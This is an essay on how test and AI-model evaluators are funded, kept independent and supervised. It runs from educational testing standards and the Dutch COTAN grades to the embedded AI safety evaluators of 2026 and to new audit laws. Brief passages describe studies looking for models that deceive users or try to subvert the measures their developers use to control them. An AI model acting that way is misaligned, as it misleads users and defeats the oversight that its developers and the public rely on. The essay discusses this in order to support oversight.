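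Reliability statistics can't reveal the school's mistake. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the test's reliability is 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical random error in a score is 15 × √(1 − 0.91), or 4.5 points. Slow reading might lower the girl's score by 20 points, but it lowers it by about the same amount every time, so it doesn't show up as random error.

The Standards therefore require a publisher to provide evidence for each use it recommends. A school that wants to use the scores for another purpose, such as judging teachers, has to find its own evidence. Tests with important consequences need stronger evidence, according to Lauress Wise's slides for a 2014 briefing, *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Wise co-chaired the committee that wrote the 2014 edition of the Standards.

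Publishers must also report how precise their scores are and remove obstacles unrelated to what the test measures. A mathematics test can be read aloud to a blind candidate without changing what it measures, but a reading test read aloud becomes a listening test. Finally, publishers must document the test's purpose, the evidence behind it and any misuse they can foresee.

A new edition of the Standards is under way. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced who would write it, and NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a first session on the revision for April 10. At a later session, AERA and NCME planned to present major proposed changes and hear members' concerns. The 2014 edition is still the newest on the Standards' website.

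### Where the Standards have force

Following the Standards is mostly voluntary. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, noted that AERA and NCME encourage their members to follow them but have no procedure for monitoring or enforcing compliance.

Courts sometimes apply the Standards in lawsuits over tests. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), Black workers at a North Carolina paper mill challenged the tests that controlled access to better jobs. Four months before the trial, the company hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a study comparing test scores with supervisors' opinions of their workers. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because it covered only experienced white workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. The Court cited the psychologists' standards of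 the time on this point.

Courts have considered similar questions in education cases. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court held that Florida couldn't deny diplomas to students who failed a literacy test unless the state showed that schools had taught what the test covered. Florida gathered that evidence, and the courts then let it enforce the test.

Federal funding creates more regular pressure, because states that accept it for schools with many poor pupils must show that their tests are valid and reliable under recognised professional standards. The Department of Education has outside experts examine the evidence, and it can demand more evidence and attach conditions to a state's grant. At the 2014 briefing, Wayne Camara of the test publisher ACT reported that nearly all state testing programmes cited the Standards.

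Elsewhere the Standards have much less force. American discrimination law generally requires an employer to justify a test only if the test disproportionately excludes some group. A useless personality test that rejects good applicants from every group at the same rate is therefore hard to challenge. Lawsuits also tend to come after people have lost jobs or diplomas because of a test.

### The Buros yearbooks

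The Buros Center for Testing, an American nonprofit, publishes the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, which Oscar Buros started in 1938. The 22nd edition reviews more than 150 tests. A new edition appears about every three years, so the center covers roughly 50 tests a year. The center's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the total covered since the 1930s at more than 7,500 tests and revisions.

Most tests get two reviews, written by volunteers with doctorates and training in measurement. According to the Buros Center for Testing's *Reviewer FAQ*, editors choose reviewers for their expertise and the quality of their earlier reviews, and avoid anyone with a known or suspected conflict of interest. A reviewer who works alone can earn two hours of professional training credit per review.

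The Buros Center for Testing's *Reviewers Guide for the Mental Measurements Yearbook Series* lists "censuring poor work" among the aims of a review. The guide allows publishers to quote up to 50 words of favourable comment from a review, in full sentences, but only with permission and only if the quotation fits the reviewer's overall opinion.

Readers pay for the reviews, either through library subscriptions or at $15 per test. Buros also sells consulting to testing programmes and audits them for accreditation, but tests on general sale can't enter the accreditation scheme. This keeps most of the money that test owners pay Buros separate from the reviews, although a company with both kinds of test could be a client and also have its products reviewed.

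The larger weakness is that the Buros Center for Testing depends on publishers to send it their tests, so a publisher that expects a bad review can send nothing. Its *Mental Measurements Yearbook* also requires enough technical documentation for a test to qualify, so a test with almost no evidence behind it escapes criticism. But a test often lacks a review for reasons unrelated to its quality, since Buros also leaves out research instruments and may not have finished reviewing a new test. Readers therefore can't safely assume the worst about an unreviewed test, the way buyers do in Lizzeri's model of certification.

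### The Dutch grades

The Dutch Committee on Testing (COTAN) grades tests for the country's psychological association. Its first published ratings, in 1969, gave each test a single grade from A to F (COTAN, 2009). It later switched to separate grades because a single one could hide very different strengths and weaknesses.

*The Dutch Review Process for Evaluating the Quality of Psychological Tests* (Evers, Sijtsma and colleagues, 2010) describes the current system. Two anonymous experts independently grade a test as "insufficient", "sufficient" or "good" on seven criteria, then discuss any disagreement. The test's author can respond before publication, but this leads to a change in fewer than 5% of cases.

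Many of COTAN's rules are numerical. For a test used in important decisions, such as hiring, reliability below 0.80 is insufficient and above 0.90 is good. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, those limits correspond to typical errors of 6.7 and 4.7 points. The test's norms, which are the scores of a comparison group, must come from at least 300 people. COTAN warns readers when norms are more than 15 years old and rates them insufficient after 20 years, unless the author shows that they still hold.

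| Criterion | Insufficient in 1982 | In 2000 | In 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical basis | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| Test materials | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| Manual | not graded separately | 28% | 23% |
| Norms | 69% | 59% | 56% |
| Reliability | 46% | 33% | 32% |
| Evidence of what the test measures | 57% (all validity evidence) | 35% | 34% |
| Evidence that it predicts outcomes | not graded separately | 67% | 59% |

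Dutch tests clearly improved, but it is harder to say how much the grades contributed. Evers and colleagues, all COTAN members, also mention better software, easier data collection and wider knowledge of how to build tests. An earlier analysis found that the improvement came much more from new tests replacing old ones than from publishers revising existing tests.

Publishers have a commercial reason to care about the grades. Some Dutch government bodies require the agencies they fund to use only tests that COTAN rates at least sufficient, and companies inviting bids often ask for "COTAN-proof" tests. This is good evidence that the grades influence buyers, but Evers and colleagues give no sales figures. COTAN itself doesn't set a pass mark. According to Boom's *De COTAN Documentatie is vernieuwd*, it awards no overall grade or seal and doesn't advise against tests with an insufficient grade.

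The grades seem to have improved tests least where research is expensive. Among the tests COTAN graded on the criterion in the last row of the table, about two thirds were insufficient in 2009, the same as in 2000. Most of these had no research on prediction. The apparent progress in that row comes from COTAN excusing 12% of tests from the criterion in 2009 because their publishers didn't claim the tests predicted anything.

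### Who pays for admission tests

A bad review has less effect when the people who pay for a test can't choose another. Universities decide which admission tests to accept, and applicants pay the fees. The publisher also earns another fee whenever an applicant retakes the test, and many do because universities often count only the best score.

The College Board and ETS are nonprofits, but they still need fees to pay their staff. If a million people a year pay $70 each for a test, a university system that accounts for a tenth of them brings the publisher $7 million a year, though the system itself pays nothing.

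A large university can therefore press a publisher to change a test in a way that a reviewer can't. In 2001 Richard Atkinson, the president of the University of California, proposed dropping the main SAT as a requirement. The following year the College Board announced a redesign that removed the word analogies Atkinson had criticised and added an essay. These changes may not have improved the test. The College Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most candidates in 2021, and the university has since stopped considering SAT scores in admissions.

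### What a survey of AI benchmarks found

AI benchmarks are usually free, but their creators also depend on the institutions that choose which benchmarks to use. A benchmark becomes well known when developers report their models' scores on it, and they can ignore one that makes their models look bad.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether language model benchmarks measure what their authors say they do. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024, and used keywords and an AI model to narrow them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

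Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About a fifth didn't define what the benchmark was meant to measure, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the questions in 12% of the benchmarks came from data that were easy to get, as did some of the questions in another 27%. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

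Questions chosen for convenience can cause the same kind of mistake as the algebra test. Writers of no-calculator exams choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Even if a model got the same high score on such an exam every time, the score wouldn't show whether it can handle awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for that kind of mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores. They are more doubtful about using it to measure logical reasoning, since it also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic.

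About 47% of the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Under COTAN's rules, that alone would earn an "insufficient". In 2009, COTAN gave 34% of Dutch tests that grade for the same kind of evidence, including tests that had evidence but whose evidence was too weak. The benchmarks seem to have done worse, though the comparison is rough because the two groups judged different products by different rules.

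Most papers in the survey had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may include some of the ones developers rely on most.

### What a permanent reviewer could add

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmark authors, but a one-off survey provides no way to enforce its use or track benchmarks afterwards. COTAN rechecks the age of every test's norms once a year. A permanent reviewer could check benchmarks every few months for contamination and for scores too high to separate good models from better ones. It could also cover company benchmarks and inspect secret questions in confidence.

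Published grades would let readers insist on a minimum standard. A regulator, for example, could reject a safety claim that relies on a benchmark graded insufficient for validity, much as Dutch agencies insist on tests graded sufficient. Benchmark authors would then have a reason to fix weaknesses, although the Dutch record suggests they would improve their documentation long before they paid for studies of whether scores predict outcomes.

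A funded reviewer could probably do the most good by supporting those studies. Evers and colleagues suggest that test publishers share the cost, and report that a Dutch group did this successfully for tests used in special education. A benchmark reviewer could pay for the research directly, for example by giving several models the same real programming jobs and checking whether those with higher benchmark scores finish more of them. For rare disasters, the reviewer would have few outcomes to compare with the scores and would have to say that this evidence is missing.

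If two experts each spent three days on a benchmark at $1,000 a day per person, grading 100 benchmarks a year would cost $600,000, not counting any new experiments. Covering that by selling reviews at Buros's price of $15 would take 40,000 sales a year, and readers could easily copy the grades. Volunteers would be cheaper, but many people with the right expertise work for AI developers or might want to. A foundation or government would be a better funder than the developers, since a developer whose model leads a benchmark would want that benchmark to get a good grade.

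## Who pays AI evaluators in 2026, and on what terms

Developers, philanthropists and governments pay for most safety evaluation of AI models, and readers pay for very little. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. These agreements determine what an evaluator can see and what it can tell the public, so they matter even to an evaluator that takes no fee.

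### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

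Anthropic is paying for the evaluations itself. It said in the announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

The fee alone wouldn't make Accenture dependent on Anthropic. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the accountants' warning level of 10% or 15%. But Faculty is much smaller than Accenture, and its managers may care a great deal about keeping the contract.

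Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. Stanciuc notes that no customer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Being a large customer gives Accenture some power over Anthropic. But Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, so a report that Claude is unsafe would hurt its sales. The closest precedent is Arthur Andersen, which sold Enron other services while auditing its accounts.

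### Donors and METR

METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The money will pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and studies of what models can do on their own, among other projects.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the labour behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or just over half a year of one person's work. If a full-time evaluator costs $500,000 a year, the labour cost about $265,000. That is slightly below $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an audit at the level of the best current practice.

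On the same assumption, a permanent team of six would cost $3 million a year. METR could keep such a team at each of four developers for almost six years if it spent the $71 million on nothing else. So finding enough skilled people and persuading developers to let them in probably limit METR more than money does.

METR most resembles Consumer Reports, except that it relies on donors instead of subscribers and can't simply buy what it tests.

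### Taxpayers and the UK AI Security Institute

British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of a £100 million taskforce the government set up in 2023. The institute doesn't need fees or donations, but the government has its own interests. In 2025 the department that runs the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services. A minister who hopes a developer will invest in Britain may not welcome a harsh report on the developer's models, even if nobody tells the institute so.

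Public funding doesn't guarantee access either, as the institute found when it could not properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. The closest precedent is the NSA's evaluation of computer systems at public expense before 2000. Vendors had more reason to cooperate with the NSA, though, because government agencies planned to use the systems it was testing.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

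Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donors, so it does not depend financially on the companies it evaluates. Operational independence is harder for a team that works on the company's own computers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank, unlike an AI company, can't make them leave. METR's position is closer to that of UL's inspectors, who also go where the product is made. Unlike UL, however, METR can't withdraw a certification mark that the company needs.

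### What Anthropic's redactions removed

METR's November assessment shows how important control over publication can be. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

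Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so METR could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

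Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly how much they can't see, but they can't check its reasoning. For example, METR's estimate from benchmark scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are. An outsider has much less evidence than METR had for choosing between these explanations.

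METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Evidence like this is especially worth publishing, because other experts might interpret it differently. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is still too young for evaluators simply to verify or audit companies' claims. If evaluators give only their judgment, other researchers can't use the evidence to develop standards.

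Redactions can also mislead readers about whether the evidence is alarming or reassuring on balance. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally strong pieces of evidence, six alarming and four reassuring, and the developer redacts six. If the developer picks the six at random, there is a 1 in 210 chance that only the four reassuring pieces remain. A developer that wanted to mislead the public could guarantee that result by redacting the six alarming pieces.

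A developer could remove the most worrying evidence from a report without meaning to mislead anyone. Detailed evidence that a new method makes AI research much faster is alarming, but it is also useful to competitors, so honest redactions to protect trade secrets will tend to remove it. METR's right to state its conclusion is a valuable protection because it lets METR warn readers even when the remaining evidence looks harmless.

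The confidential reports in the security schemes leave readers in a similar position, but METR can at least describe most of what is missing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

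Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six. The team will examine training, safety tests and the use of models inside OpenAI for signs that models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. It will also study whether the models' written reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.

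| Assessment | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |
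| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But the rule about employees could still keep a lot from being published. An employee's warning is most useful when no document records the problem, which is also when Apollo will find it hardest to publish without OpenAI's help.

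The limit on Transluce is even stricter. If it discovers that an unreleased model deceives its users, it can't include that result in its public report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. This gives someone above OpenAI's managers a chance to act. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

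Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what staff say to each other about a problem. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, though it may still make the models safer. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups without being forced to, but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

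OpenAI's arrangements most resemble Common Criteria, in which the vendor decides what the laboratory examines, although a Common Criteria laboratory at least works to a fixed international standard.

### The open letter

On the day Anthropic announced its contract with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of evaluators, published an open letter on how such work should be done. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and sets five conditions.

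The first concerns independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern them, and no reward should depend on what they find. Evaluators also should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, and Accenture clearly fails this condition.

Under the second condition, each developer should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI has chosen four, but their subjects overlap only partly. If two evaluators never examine the same question, they can't disagree about the answer, and readers lose the check that repeat measurements provided in Gujarat.

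The third condition is openness about methods, findings, access and contract terms. The signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, but want a time limit on the redaction process. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the developer's board without a manager filtering what they say. Transluce's direct line to the board committee meets this requirement, but the ban on publishing results about internal models goes well beyond the redactions the letter allows.

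The fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions or for choosing reasonable methods that the developer dislikes. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after a harsh report. METR's donors provide that funding, while Accenture relies for funding on the company it evaluates.

The fifth is the same access as the developer's highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees. Exceptions would protect data belonging to customers and other outsiders. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to this.

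### AEF-1 and its gaps

The same group publishes a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which evaluators can use to report the conditions they worked under. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. METR and SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks, were among the first to adopt it, and Transluce will use it in its final report on OpenAI. Like the Standards for educational tests, it comes from within the profession and is voluntary.

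Section 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Its third item covers ownership stakes, including those held by a competitor of the developer, and its fifth covers whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

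Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the word "simultaneously" leaves a large gap. An evaluator can answer "no" about someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, but the checklist still said "no". A researcher advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, was credited as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. A third person left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI, but the checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

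The job talks are the most worrying case, because the evaluator stood to gain from Anthropic's goodwill while judging the company. But the public knows about them because METR disclosed more than the checklist required. A former employee's bias is harder to predict, since people who leave a company may feel loyal to it or angry with it.

The checklist's specific questions would also miss all the family conflicts of interest in a case Bak-Coleman imagines. A man gives his sister his shares in an AI company and leaves the company to start an evaluator. Their father is an investor in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the brother is evaluating the company, the sister offers him a well-paid job there.

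Section 2.2 also doesn't bar competitors from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

OpenAI can protect itself here because it can easily find out who owns shares in its assessor. OpenAI's own interest in Goodfire is probably a bigger concern for readers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An offer to buy an evaluator gives its owners a reason to please the developer, much as a job offer gives an employee a reason to please a prospective employer.

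### Donors who own shares in developers

Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still have financial ties to them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities they fund, to evaluators. Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement, and staff move between all these organizations.

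Suppose a donor owns $500 million of shares in a developer and gives an evaluator $10 million. A report that lowered the value of the shares by 2% would cost the donor as much as the grant did. The donor could influence the evaluator without asking for anything, because the evaluator knows it will approach the same donor for its next grant.

Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, so they no longer profit personally. Bak-Coleman expects this reply and thinks the issue is whether the public can trust the whole structure. A charity that holds the shares also has a financial stake in the developer, because the money it can give away rises and falls with the developer's value.

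To test for a conflict of interest, METR's staff write down the full details and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the donors by asking how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded the charities behind a pollution evaluator.

Most people would be suspicious of an AI evaluator whose donors have invested in the companies it evaluates, and evaluators should take that seriously. But the investments alone don't show that its reports are biased. Many donors to AI safety give because they fear the technology, so they may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Evidence of bias would have to come from the reports, for example if they were consistently gentler on companies the donors had invested in.

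### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September 2026, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges also thinks the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

Gyges questions METR's independence, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under rules that strict.

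METR's November reports weaken this argument, because a captured evaluator would probably not have disputed Anthropic's public position on its warning threshold. But METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, which was the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. We can't tell from two reports how METR would behave if it disagreed with Anthropic about that risk.

Gyges's point about staffing is harder to answer. Two and a half people can investigate one question well, but they can't watch everything that happens in a company with thousands of employees. They have to rely on documents and interviews to decide where to look.

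Gyges is also right that METR is at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it. If Anthropic made METR leave, METR could announce it publicly. That would be embarrassing for Anthropic, but the company would probably lose few customers.

Stricter rules on personal ties would shrink an already small pool of experts, because many of the few people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer. If half of the 100 people qualified for a job had worked for a developer in the past four years, a 48-month ban would exclude 50 people, who might include some of the best. That is a good reason to let conflicted experts contribute, but it doesn't justify leaving past jobs off a checklist, since listing them takes almost no effort.

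When American heart associations write medical guidelines, an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. An AI evaluator could similarly let a developer's former employee explain how the developer's systems work, then leave the conclusion to colleagues without such ties.

Evaluators' editorial control over their reports is another defence, and the open letter makes it part of the first condition. It stops a developer from rewriting a report, but an evaluator who hopes for a job or an invitation to return may still soften the report themselves.

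### Free credits and the next invitation

Evaluators that take no fee often accept free use of developers' models, which developers otherwise charge for by the token, a small piece of text. METR says AI companies have given it tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic also supplied free tokens for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

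Such gifts matter if an evaluator has built its budget around them. If a developer gives it $2.5 million worth of tokens a year, replacing them would cost as much as employing five people at $500,000 each. Donors could cover that, and the evaluator could publish the tokens' value so that readers can judge for themselves. The evaluator may also be using the developer's own model to analyse evidence about the developer, in which case errors in the model's analysis could end up in the report.

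Donors can't provide the access that evaluators need from AI developers. Transluce's project at OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. The two organizations plan to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second.

The prospect of losing future access can influence evaluators even if no one at OpenAI threatens them. Michalek, the former Moody's analyst, described the same kind of unspoken pressure there. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this use of access as leverage. The open letter opposes retaliation in general, but a developer can decline to renew a pilot without giving a reason, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a harsh report was the cause.

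## Laws and proposals for choosing, funding and supervising AI evaluators

In 2026, AI evaluators work inside developers because the developers let them. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring large developers to accept an outside audit, starting in 2028. Each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor, but several proposals would change that.

### What Illinois will require

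Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The law's audit rule covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer pay the auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but it does need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

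The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers other business between an evaluator and a developer, such as Accenture's with Anthropic. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest online platforms, is clearer. It bars an auditor that has sold related services to the platform in the previous year.

The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must state who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, so they may learn little more than the public does.

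The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which are mostly to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe it truthfully. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, but the developer decides how strict its commitments are. A developer that promises little will find the audit easy to pass, much like a Common Criteria vendor that writes a modest Security Target.

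A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A deep audit could cost $1 million or more, so the first penalty may be no higher than the cost of complying, though few large companies would break the law so openly. The Act sets no penalty for auditors who do poor work and doesn't assign anyone to check that work.

The companies to be audited also had some say in the rules. The Daily Herald reported that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

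### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate frontier developers, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the earlier approach as relying on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. These laws make it risky to publish a false statement, but an outsider still has to discover that it is false.

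The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out when developers need independent assessments, as Tech Policy Press observes. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. A model is exempt if it is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. A developer is also exempt if it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

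The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers unattractive terms is more likely to qualify for it. The developer chooses the evaluator and sends its safety report to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publishing one would help assess or reduce the risk.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest arrangement now in law to Gujarat's assigned auditors, because the developer cannot choose or reject the experts.

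### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Under the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

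In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but they have until January 31 to set minimum standards for their technical safety controls. The auditors will therefore be hired before there are agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

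The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then passes them. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN asks for rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that sell audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors. But their worry is reasonable, because New York's vehicle inspectors competed for customers by being lenient.

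### The bill that Politico published

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

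Illinois, which has the strictest state law, doesn't license auditors either, so the leaked bill was no weaker on this point. Licensing could also shut out small specialist groups, which do much of the best work now. But a supervisor needs some way to stop a bad evaluator from working, as OSHA can by withdrawing a laboratory's recognition. If a developer opposes licensing for its own evaluators, people will probably ask what it would put in place instead.

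### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system, which would start by applying AI Assurance Level 1, the best current practice, to every developer whose models are no more than a year behind the leaders. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. For example, they might look at how staff use an unreleased model, which tests of the public version would miss.

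An auditor's conclusions would state the conditions they depend on and, unlike Common Criteria certificates, would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held. For example, a conclusion that assumed a model couldn't use the internet would expire the day the developer gave the model internet access.

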